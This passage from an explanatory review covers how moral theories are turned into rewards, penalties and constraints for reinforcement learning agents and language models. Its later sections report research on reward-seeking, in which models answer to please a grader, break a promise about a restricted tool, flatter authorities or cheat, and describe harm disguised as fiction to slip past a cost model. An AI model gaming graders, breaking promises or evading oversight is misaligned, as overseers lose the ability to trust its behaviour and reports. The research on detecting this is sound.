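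Brown's other two limits also apply to rewards. A theory may hold that in some dilemmas every option is wrong, but if there are finitely many options and each has a numerical score, at least one always ranks best. Some philosophers have also proposed circular rankings, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option is worse than some other. Numerical scores cannot represent such a ranking. Constraints can represent a dilemma, because there may be no policy that satisfies them all, but they then give the agent no guidance.

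The remaining limit concerns theories that require only "enough" good. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the most welfare available. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80, only the first two are right. If the option worth 120 is replaced by one worth 60, the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. No single ranking gives these verdicts, since it would have to place 80 below 100 in the first case and level with it in the second. A constraint can give them if the designer sets the threshold at 80 per cent of the most welfare attainable in each situation.

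Representing a moral permission can require more than one ranking of acts. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers with the same pain need only one each. Most people think you may keep the pills or give them away. The Stanford entry describes a theory that allows both. The theory ranks acts once by other people's welfare and once by everyone's welfare with yours counted ten times. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both rankings. Keeping the pills scores 0 and 10, and giving them away scores 2 and 2, so neither beats the other on both. This test for permissibility is nearly the definition of a Pareto-optimal policy. A multi-objective method could therefore give a household robot a set of permissible ways to balance its owner's interests against other people's, without treating any one of them as required.

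Even if a theory can be consequentialised, it may not translate into an ordinary reward. Consequentialisers rank whole outcomes, including everything that happened along the way, whereas a return adds up the value of separate steps. Brown cites G. E. Moore's warning that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. An apology, for example, is worth something after an injury and pointless without one. The reward can reflect this if the state records the injury.

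Critics also object that consequentialising gets the explanation wrong. They say a broken promise is a bad outcome because breaking it was wrong, not the other way round. In another of their examples, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation of why you shouldn't is that the sixth person isn't a mere means to your ends. An explanation based on your preferred outcomes can sound as if you care only about not being a killer yourself.

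Consequentialisers have replies, including that respect for the victim may explain your preference. But some don't need a reply. Seth Lazar, for example, consequentialises his deontological theory only to extend it with decision theory to cases with imperfect information. A designer who wants only good behaviour is in much the same position.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

An absolute ban on killing innocent people forbids an act that the agent knows would kill one, but most acts carry only some risk of doing so. Huemer describes three ways to extend the ban to these acts. The first is to forbid any risk at all, but then you couldn't drive a friend to the airport, just as a car that ranks safety above everything else could never drive anywhere. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to kill, but almost no acts are. The third is the obvious compromise of forbidding acts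 whose risk exceeds a threshold.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object to this compromise with a case about two skiers, which the Stanford entry on uncertainty and Huemer also discuss. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting him. Your theory requires you to shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately, but absolutely forbids shooting one who doesn't realise what he is doing.

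Suppose the risk threshold is 5 per cent, and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent. Judging each shot separately would permit you to shoot both skiers with two bullets, but would still forbid shooting both with a single bullet, since that one shot would carry the full 7.84 per cent risk. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets could make this difference.

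The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when designers limit the probability of a violation. Dargasz defines respecting a moral constraint as following a sequence of actions along which the agent "remains sufficiently unlikely" to violate it. If the limit applies to each step separately, risks can build up over an episode, as they did with the shield that ignored past risks. Applying it to the whole episode prevents this, but risks also add up across episodes. A robot with a 4 per cent risk of injuring someone each day stays within a daily limit of 5 per cent, yet has a 98 per cent chance of injuring at least one person in 100 days.

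The one-bullet case has a counterpart in how designers choose the size of an agent's steps. If the constraint applies to each step separately, splitting a manoeuvre into two steps can turn a forbidden act into two permissible ones.

One reply is to apply the threshold to everything an agent does. Huemer objects that the theory would then forbid nearly any justice system. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials. If each jury counted only its own past risks, one that had already convicted somebody with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need stronger evidence than a new jury. Similarly, a robot with a daily risk budget would take more care around a pedestrian in the evening than in the morning, just because it had already used most of its budget.

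Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. You may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 4 per cent risk of being wrongly killed. This seems fairer than a single total, but Huemer gives an example in which it goes badly wrong. A soldier can end a war, and save many more lives than it costs, in any of three ways:

| Tactic | Risk to each potential victim | Expected innocent deaths |
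|---|---|---|
| Shoot one person who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building where 500 people are either all innocent or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent people | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If the threshold is 10 per cent per person, only the first tactic exceeds it. Under the theory, destroying a city would be preferable to taking a slightly greater risk with one person's life.

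Constrained reinforcement learning can limit both each person's risk and the expected number of victims, which would rule out destroying the city. This seems better than either limit alone. But someone still has to choose both limits, and the limit on expected victims has to grow with the size of the operation, or it would forbid every large hospital or transport system.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is certain counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. This is a penalty. A large enough penalty forbids nearly everything an absolute ban would, but still allows the car to drive.

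A ban can also be absolute when a violation is certain but allow small risks. The Stanford entry describes a proposal in which the value of saving lives levels off. Suppose saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify killing an innocent person for certain, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent. However, an agent near the upper bound gains almost nothing from saving more lives, so it becomes extremely cautious. A reinforcement learning agent also has to keep a running count of lives saved, as it does for a per-episode criterion, because a total that levels off isn't a sum of fixed rewards per life.

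Some deontologists think that penalties for harm miss part of what is wrong with taking risks. Someone who recklessly endangers you may wrong you even if you escape unhurt, but a cost based only on injuries would be zero. Designers can deal with this case by putting a cost on the risky act itself, such as passing a pedestrian too closely at speed, so that the agent incurs the cost whether or not it hits anyone.

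### Ross's duties and the price of morality

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that we have several basic duties and that each can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) explains that he believed any theory with a single principle was bound to fail. Two early systems applied a related theory of biomedical duties. MedEthEx gave advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl reminded elderly patients to take their medication.

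In Ross's view, a duty's importance depends on the situation, so a fixed weight for each duty doesn't capture his theory. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) therefore uses a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s. The penalty for careless driving, for example, can be larger near a crowd than on an empty road.

This is part of a general framework that keeps ethics separate from the task. A moral principle is a function that takes a whole policy and returns "moral" or "immoral". The agent then looks for the moral policy with the highest task value. Svegliato and colleagues use "price of morality" for the task value this policy loses compared with the best policy without the principle. If no policy is moral, the system is "unrealizable", and they say the developer should reconsider the system's moral implications.

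They wrote simplified versions of three theories:

- **Divine command theory:** the policy must have no chance of entering any forbidden state.
- **Ross's duties:** the expected total penalty for neglected duties must not exceed a tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics:** in each state it visits, the policy may take only an action that a moral exemplar took in that state.

They tested these on a simulated car that travels between places in a city. It can drive below, at or above the speed limit, and pedestrian traffic is heavy 20 per cent of the time. The table shows how much task value the car lost on each of three journeys:

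| Principle | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Never speed, and slow down in heavy traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Cautious exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

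The stricter set of commands and the cautious exemplars add exactly the same amount of time to every journey, because the exemplars drive at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest way to obey the commands. Two theories with very different explanations produced the same driving, as consequentialisers would expect.

The price of morality tells designers how much a principle worsens task performance, but a low price doesn't show that the principle is right. Designers can also use it to find problems in the specification. Svegliato and colleagues' second set of exemplars nearly doubled the cost of the second journey, and a transport company might reasonably question whether virtue requires staying off highways.

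The version of Ross's theory has a more serious problem. Ross allows an agent to neglect a duty for the sake of a stronger one, but this version lets the car neglect its duties in order to arrive sooner, as long as the average penalty stays within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes drove above the speed limit on the first road in light traffic, choosing at random when to do so. A closer translation would remove the penalty whenever a stronger duty justifies the neglect, and set the tolerance for the remaining penalties at or near zero.

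In a small study, seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car satisfy moral requirements, once by changing its reward and once by stating duties. All the policies based on duties met the requirements and were optimal for the task. Most of those based on rewards were too slow or committed too many violations. Stating duties was also faster, taking 24 minutes on average compared with 45 for changing the reward.

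This suggests that separating ethics from the task helps developers, but the comparison favoured the new method because one requirement was stated as an average. The car was to commit a certain violation "at most once in expectation". The framework accepts such a limit directly, whereas the experts had to find a suitable penalty by trial and error. A requirement about each journey would have been a harder test of the framework.

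Svegliato and colleagues left utilitarianism and Kantianism for later work. Utilitarianism is a poor fit for a principle that classifies each policy as either moral or immoral. If only the policies that maximise welfare count as moral, the task objective is used just to break ties between them.

### Uncertainty between theories

Designers may not know which moral theory to choose. Ecoffet and Lehman give each theory a credence, the degree of belief that it is correct, and the credences add up to 1. The simplest approach is to multiply each theory's scores by its credence, add the results and use the total as the reward.

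The theories' scores are difficult to combine because they have no common unit. In the trolley table, an agent that gives each theory a credence of 50 per cent diverts the trolley towards one person if it would otherwise hit more than two. If we multiply all the deontological scores by 100, deontology still recommends the same acts, but the agent diverts the trolley only if it would otherwise hit more than 101 people. A theory with enormous penalties can also dominate the decision at a low credence. At 1 per cent, a penalty of 10,000 still takes 100 off an act's weighted score.

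Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence rather than its units. In their first method, Nash voting, the theories act as competing agents with equal voting budgets. At each step, they cast votes for or against actions, and the program weights these votes by credence. In an episode with only one dilemma, each theory uses its whole budget on its favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence always wins, whether two people or a hundred are on the track. The method also did not choose to divert the trolley towards two people, a compromise between pushing the man and doing nothing.

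Their other method, variance voting, uses the theories' real preferences and puts them on a common scale by dividing each theory's scores by how much they typically vary. Suppose the trolley threatens two people in half of the episodes and ten in the other half, and the agent can divert it towards one person. The standard deviation is about 3.2 for the utilitarian scores and 0.5 for the deontological ones. The deontological preference for doing nothing is a difference of 1 point, so its strength is 2. The utilitarian preference for diverting the trolley has a strength of 0.3 when two people are in danger and 2.8 when ten are. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley only when ten people are in danger.

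Variance voting can also produce compromises. If five people are always on the track in the version with the large man, the two theories' scores happen to have the same spread. With the theories weighted equally, the combined scores are then −5 for doing nothing, −5 for pushing the man and −3 for diverting the trolley towards two people, so the agent diverts the trolley.

However, adding an option that both theories forbid can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that would harm a huge number of people, with a score of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. In the example with two or ten people, this raises the standard deviations to about 140 and 4.5. The utilitarian preference for saving ten people then has a strength of only 0.06, against 0.22 for doing nothing, so the agent lets the ten people die.

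No voting method avoids every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a deterministic method always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, one voter decides everything. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the right compromise may depend on the application.

Once the standard deviations settle, variance voting is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its standard deviation. The designer therefore still influences the weights indirectly, by choosing which situations and actions to include in the environment. An agent trained where utilitarian stakes are usually enormous will give less weight to a moderate loss of life than one trained where such losses are the worst that can happen.

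### Choosing a form for each requirement

Different parts of a theory may need different forms. Suppose a care robot offers a patient a tablet and she refuses. It could accept her refusal, remind her later, call a nurse, or hide the tablet in her food. The table shows one way to divide up the requirements:

| Form | Requirement it suits | What speaks for it | How it fails | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
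| Objective | A good that we want more of | It keeps benefits visible and comparable | Large benefits can outweigh serious wrongs | The patient's health |
| Penalty | A duty that stronger reasons can outweigh | It can change with the situation and is easy to train on | A poorly chosen size gives too many violations, or prevents justified ones | The pressure that each reminder puts on her |
| Average limit | A burden that evens out for the people who bear it | It uses a quantity that people can understand and debate | Good episodes can offset very bad ones | Unnecessary calls to the nurse |
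| Per-episode cap | A harm that builds up for one person | Nobody pays for someone else's good outcome | It needs a running count and depends on where an episode starts | Reminders about one dose |
| Shield | An act that the agent must never knowingly do | It can also protect people during training | It needs a reliable model and may leave no safe action | Hiding the tablet in her food |

Reminders show why the form matters. Suppose each reminder has a 20 per cent chance of changing the patient's mind, and a heart tablet is worth 20 points to her health, so a reminder is worth 4 points on average. If each reminder carries a 1-point penalty for pressuring her, the robot does best to keep reminding her until she gives in, while a 5-point penalty means it never reminds her. No fixed penalty makes it try a few times and then stop, because the next reminder is always worth the same.

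An average limit of three reminders per refused dose doesn't help either. Suppose half of the refusals are of heart tablets and half are of vitamins worth only 2 points, and the penalty for each reminder is 1 point. The robot never mentions the vitamins again, but it reminds a patient who refuses a heart tablet five times on average before she gives in. The overall average is 2.5 reminders per refusal, which is within the limit, yet about one heart patient in ten gets more than ten.

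A cap of three reminders per dose protects every patient, and about half of those who refuse a heart tablet still change their minds. Ross might prefer a penalty that rises with each reminder. With penalties of 1, 3 and 5 points for the first, second and third reminders, the robot would remind a patient twice about a heart tablet and not at all about a vitamin. The rising penalty takes account of what is at stake, but the robot still needs to count its reminders.

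The ban on hiding the tablet should cover only the robot's own actions. If the cost also counted tablets hidden by other people, the robot might hide one tablet to stop a relative from hiding two. The shield also has to distinguish hiding a tablet from crushing it into yoghurt at the patient's request, which is acceptable.

The penalty for persisting after she refuses should depend on whether she understands what she is refusing. If she thinks the tablet belongs to someone else, explaining the mistake puts little pressure on her and may be what she would want, but if she understands the treatment and has had enough of it, the same persistence is disrespectful. The robot can only estimate whether she understands from what she says and does.

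## Who supplies the objectives and constraints, and whether they can be learned

A care robot that stops after three reminders does so because somebody chose the number three. An engineer, a care home, a panel of nurses and the patient might each choose differently. Under the heading "whose ethics?", Vishwanath and colleagues sorted some of the papers in their review by who made such choices:

| Who supplies the ethics | Papers | What can go wrong |
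|---|---|---|
| Designer, developer or researcher | 4 | One team's biases reach thousands of people |
| User | 2 | Responsibility moves to the user, who may find all the settings a burden |
| Expert who demonstrates good behaviour | 3 | The expert may know only one moral outlook |
| Co-operating person or human-machine team | 5 | It is hard to tell what the system has learned |

The people who supply the ethical objectives and constraints may also not be the people affected. For example, a parcel robot's customers are rarely in the crowds it moves through. If they set the penalty for jostling people, they will be choosing it with the least to lose if it is too low.

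Vishwanath and colleagues urge researchers to declare their ethical assumptions, because anyone who extends the work may otherwise pass them on. A useful declaration for the care robot would cover who chose three reminders, whether they consulted any patients, and how the robot behaves with two or five instead.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

Designers can also try to learn the numbers from people. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the Pac-Man system used, assumes that a demonstrator acts optimally for some unknown reward and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. But many rewards explain the same behaviour.

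Suppose a courier shows the parcel robot how to cross the square and always walks around the crowd. This route is best at any penalty above 12 points per person jostled, so the demonstrations fit a penalty of 13 as well as one of 100. The size of the penalty matters once the detour grows to 30 steps and its return falls to −10. At a penalty of 13 the short cut is worth 9.5 and the robot should take it, while at 100 it is worth −34 and the robot should still go round.

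Another method is to show people two episodes and ask which they prefer. Researchers usually assume that the chance of preferring episode A to episode B is e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)), where R is the total reward the person would give each episode. If A's total is one point higher, it has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and if it is three points higher, the chance is 95 per cent. Training adjusts the learned reward until it predicts people's answers well. Comparisons can include bad episodes, which a good demonstrator would never produce.

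*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines the two methods. It first learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations. It then learns how to weight those rewards from a person's comparisons of pairs of episodes, made while the agent is still training.

The parcel robot can learn how much weight to give jostling by asking a person to compare two trips. Suppose it treats a penalty of 3 points per person jostled and a penalty of 9 as equally likely. It asks whether the person prefers a trip through the crowd that earns 16 points before any penalty and jostles one pedestrian, or a trip round the crowd that earns 10 and jostles nobody. With a penalty of 3, the trip through the crowd is three points better, and with a penalty of 9 it is three points worse. If the person prefers the way round, the robot should now assign a 95 per cent probability to the penalty of 9. Comparing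 two trips that jostle nobody would have given it no information about the penalty, so the system looks for pairs where either answer would rule out many possible weights.

In one test, an agent on a small grid had to escort six lost people and also spend time at a fire extinguisher. The system was given the reward for using the extinguisher and used 50 demonstrations to learn the value of helping people. After about ten questions, the agent consistently saved everyone, though it did less work on the fire. After 25 questions, it closely matched the stated preferences.

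A program supplied all of these demonstrations and answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people who are tired, inconsistent or unsure. The program's preferences were also easy to reproduce. It preferred whichever episode saved more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties, and a weighted sum can reproduce that strict ranking. The method searches only among weighted sums, so it would not find a policy like the delivery robot's B, which lies inside the hull.

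Each expert contributes an objective, but whoever answers the comparison questions sets the weights. A nurse, a relative and a patient could all demonstrate good care, and the robot's behaviour would still depend heavily on which of them answered the questions. Peschl and colleagues say that technical methods alone can't determine which values to build in.

### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

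In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split the problem differently. They first learn what each value means in a given setting from comparisons that score how much better one episode is than another by that value. They then infer from a person's behavior how much weight that person gives each value.

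On a simulated firefighting task with two values, professionalism and proximity, this recovered the weights almost exactly. A weighting of 0.2 and 0.8 came back as 0.201 and 0.800. Their other test was choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's, by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. These are three of the ten simulated drivers:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
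|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the bottom row gave sustainability no weight, but the method inferred a weight of 15 per cent. Faster roads in this network also use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. The learned policy still chose the same routes as the driver, apart from ties. But if a slow, fuel-efficient road were added, a policy using the learned weights might choose it.

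A society contains many people with different priorities. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that its members roughly agree on what each value means and disagree about how much it matters. Their algorithm learns one shared reward for each value, a set of groups with different weights, and a policy for each group. It works as follows:

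1. It makes a first guess at the rewards and groups from an existing set of comparisons.
2. The agent acts in the environment, using the weights of a randomly chosen group.
3. At intervals, the algorithm shows some members of the society pairs of these new episodes. They say which is better by each value, and which is better overall by their own priorities.
4. It moves each member to the group whose weights best predict that member's answers, then adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the answers better.
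5. It updates the policies and returns to step 2.

They tested it on the firefighting task and on Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' simulated car, using programs in place of people. One competing method used only the existing comparisons. Another, PbMORL, gathered answers to questions during training but searched for groups only afterwards.

| Task | Method | Overall preferences predicted | Agreement on the worst-learned value | Groups found |
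|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters (15 members, 5 sets of weights) | Existing comparisons only | 91.5% | 85.8% | 2 |
| | PbMORL | 92.2% | 86.3% | 2–4 |
| | New algorithm | 96.8% | 95.1% | 4–5 |
| Car (28 members, 14 sets of weights) | Existing comparisons only | 77.1% | 62.8% | 1–5 |
| | PbMORL | 89.0% | 64.9% | 5–9 |
| | New algorithm | 90.8% | 74.8% | 4–6 |

The new algorithm predicted preferences best on both tasks, but in the car task it was only slightly better than PbMORL and got about a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong. In the firefighting task, fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly Pareto-optimal, although most were close.

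The method that used only existing comparisons predicted more than 90% of the firefighters' preferences, including in comparisons it had not seen. But the policies trained on its rewards scored 0 on a measure of how much of the range of good outcomes a set of policies covers, while policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5. Training had led the agent into behaviour that the comparisons did not cover, where the learned rewards were wrong. The new algorithm, which kept collecting preferences about the agent's latest behaviour, scored 39.

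Both studies assume that people share the meaning of each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this may not hold in a multicultural society. It may not hold in a town square either, if some people think brushing against a sleeve counts as jostling and others don't. Weighting the values differently can't represent that disagreement.

Separate policies for separate groups suit a personal assistant, which can behave differently for each owner, but a parcel robot meets every group on the same pavement and can follow only one policy at a time. For the robot, someone has to combine the groups' priorities, which raises much the same problems as combining moral theories.

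### Separate scores for help and harm

Learning from comparisons is also the usual way to train language models to behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score covers everything the raters cared about, so an evasive answer and a dangerous one may get equally low scores.

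*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, turned this into constrained reinforcement learning. People judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. A reward model r learns from the helpfulness judgements, and a cost model c learns from the harmfulness judgements. The language model then learns to maximise the average of r while keeping the average of c at or below a limit d.

Training enforces the limit with the same Lagrangian method as for the parcel robot. Each answer is an episode and receives its reward and cost when complete. A moving average of recent costs determines how the weight of the penalty for harm changes. Another penalty discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

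Some evidence suggests that one score would not be enough. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of human judgements for this purpose, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and human labels of whether an answer was safe. It also reports an early run on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in which the costs of answers to hostile prompts fell after training. But a cost model assigned those costs, so the result chiefly shows that the language model learned to give answers that this kind of model rates as low-cost.

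The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so harmless answers can offset seriously harmful ones. Suppose a harmless answer has a cost of −1, a seriously harmful one has a cost of 20, and the limit is 0. The model could then give a seriously harmful answer to one prompt in 21 and still comply.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of the later methods that address this. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high statistical confidence. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. In the simplest version of such a constraint, the trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This prevents many mild answers from making up for a few terrible ones.

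Other successors change how the trade-off is made:

- SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, which avoids the reinforcement learning stage.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of a price that training adjusts.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it writes.
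- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than the methods it was compared with.

Researchers can reuse cost models from earlier projects. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on the Safe RLHF problem, using existing reward and cost models with 7 billion parameters each. Reuse saves a lot of work, but it also means that one group of annotators' judgments continue to define harm in experiments they had no part in.

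### Moral rewards written by hand

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) argues against relying on human feedback because it leaves a model's values implicit and dependent on who the raters were. The paper proposes explicit moral rewards instead and tests them on Gemma2-2b, a small language model.

The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The prompt never named the game and called the moves "action1" and "action2", to stop the model from falling back on what it had read about the dilemma. Its opponent copied the model's previous move. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

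| Reward | Definition | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated | To keep this norm almost always, and mostly to cooperate |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Selfish and deontological | Its own points, with the same penalty | To keep the norm, while defecting about half of the time overall |

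The penalty of 3 is easier to check than most learned rewards. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does in that round, so any penalty above 1 removes the immediate temptation to defect.

Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four other games, with the moves renamed. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model kept cooperating even in a game where the players can get the highest total payoff only by defecting. It had apparently learned to cooperate, because the reward favoured that in training, rather than to maximise the total. The mistake was easy to spot because the reward was explicit, so anyone can work out what a utilitarian should have done.

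In another check, they swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", and the models could not adapt. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the training and test games were too alike to prove that a moral principle had carried over.

Later results are mixed. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, reports that training on purely numerical games cut a language model's harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive environments. This happened with repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, but not with two-player games of reciprocity, the family that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The training environment also had to be about as complex as the model could handle.

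Hand-written rewards are also limited in practice because someone must define them for each environment. The utilitarian reward requires the agent to know everyone else's payoffs. In a game, the agent can easily read these from a table of points, but a care robot has no such table.

One way round this is to have another language model judge. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) keeps the prisoner's dilemma but rewards moral reasoning instead of moral actions. A language model scores each explanation from 0 to 4 on qualities such as consistency with deontological principles and whether the reasoning supports the action. Nobody had checked these scores against human moral judgements. The judge's instructions may be explicit, but the values it applies come partly from its own training, so the question of whose ethics the agent learns now also applies to the judge.

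### Learning to please the grader

Any learned score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and training rewards whatever raises the score. An agent may find behaviour that scores higher than it should, as the firefighting agent did. A more capable model could also work out what its grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 after reading a stray block of data that mentions a grader that rewards even numbers.

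Reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a reward-seeker and a model that tries to do the right thing act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Telling a model what the grader rewards isn't reliable either, since the model may treat the statement as a test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs, with each favouring the style its documents say the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

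They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, while their responses to other authorities changed much less.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

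| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to flatter a different authority: the user, the grader or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority each time. They also tested a model that another group had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A different cheating model showed a much smaller change, consistent with its weaker tendency to cheat.

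These experiments don't show that constrained reinforcement learning fails. Højmark and colleagues did not train any model with a separate cost, so they had none to compare with a model trained on a single reward. A constraint written as a shield also works regardless of what the agent is trying to please, as long as the shield recognises the forbidden action.

A learned cost gives less protection, because a cost model is a grader too. Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers from a language model are harmful, 5 stated bluntly and 5 presented as fiction, and that the cost model detects only the blunt ones. If the limit is 1 in 100, the Lagrangian method raises the penalty for harm, but only in response to the harm that the cost model detects. The language model can then meet the limit by refusing the blunt requests or by answering them as fiction too. If it answers them as fiction, 10 of every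 100 answers are still harmful, but the measured cost is zero and the penalty begins to fall.

The results also make good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. If a team had tested the late version of o3 only when it believed honesty was rewarded, they would have seen it keep its promise in 91 per cent of runs. Penalising the broken promises might not help much, since the model could learn only that graders penalise them in that situation. Anyone who claims that a method produces ethical behaviour therefore needs to know how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody is scoring its ethics.

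Hand-written specifications can also be gamed. In Alcaraz's example, a driver gets past a red light by making two right turns and a U-turn. But people can read a written rule and find the loophole, which is much harder with a neural network's representation of harm.

### Whether separate objectives help

Supporters of multi-objective methods reply that separate scores make such failures easier to see and correct. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixing the weights before training hides the trade-offs and leaves no room to adjust them. With separate scores, people can see what a decision traded away, as with the household robot that smashed a vase, and an engineer can tighten the limit on harm without changing the measure of helpfulness.

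They propose training a set of policies in advance, each for a different balance of objectives. The system starts with the policy that seems most likely to suit the user, watches for reactions such as facial expressions, and switches to another policy, without retraining, if the user seems unhappy. If none of the policies satisfies the user, an objective may be missing.

This helps if the scores are right and only the balance between them is wrong. It can't correct a wrong score, as in the example of harm disguised as fiction, where helpfulness is high and measured harm is zero, so both scores look excellent despite the harm.

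Separate scores do make that error easier to look for. Reviewers can take a sample of answers, judge only how harmful they are, and compare their judgements with the cost model's scores. With a single reward, there is no harm score to compare. The reviewers' judgements have to stay out of training, or the language model may learn to please the reviewers as well. Researchers could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' test by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the cost model penalises and the same beliefs about what counts as helpful.

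Harland and colleagues acknowledge that a system reviewing itself through users' reactions has one more signal to game, and may hide the problem from the people who should notice it. The system also corrects itself only after doing something unwelcome, so they suggest that it may owe the user an explanation and some form of repair. Switching policies is probably enough when a user dislikes a chatbot's joke, but a patient who finds that a robot has hidden a tablet in her food may not trust it with her next meal, even if it behaves well from then on.
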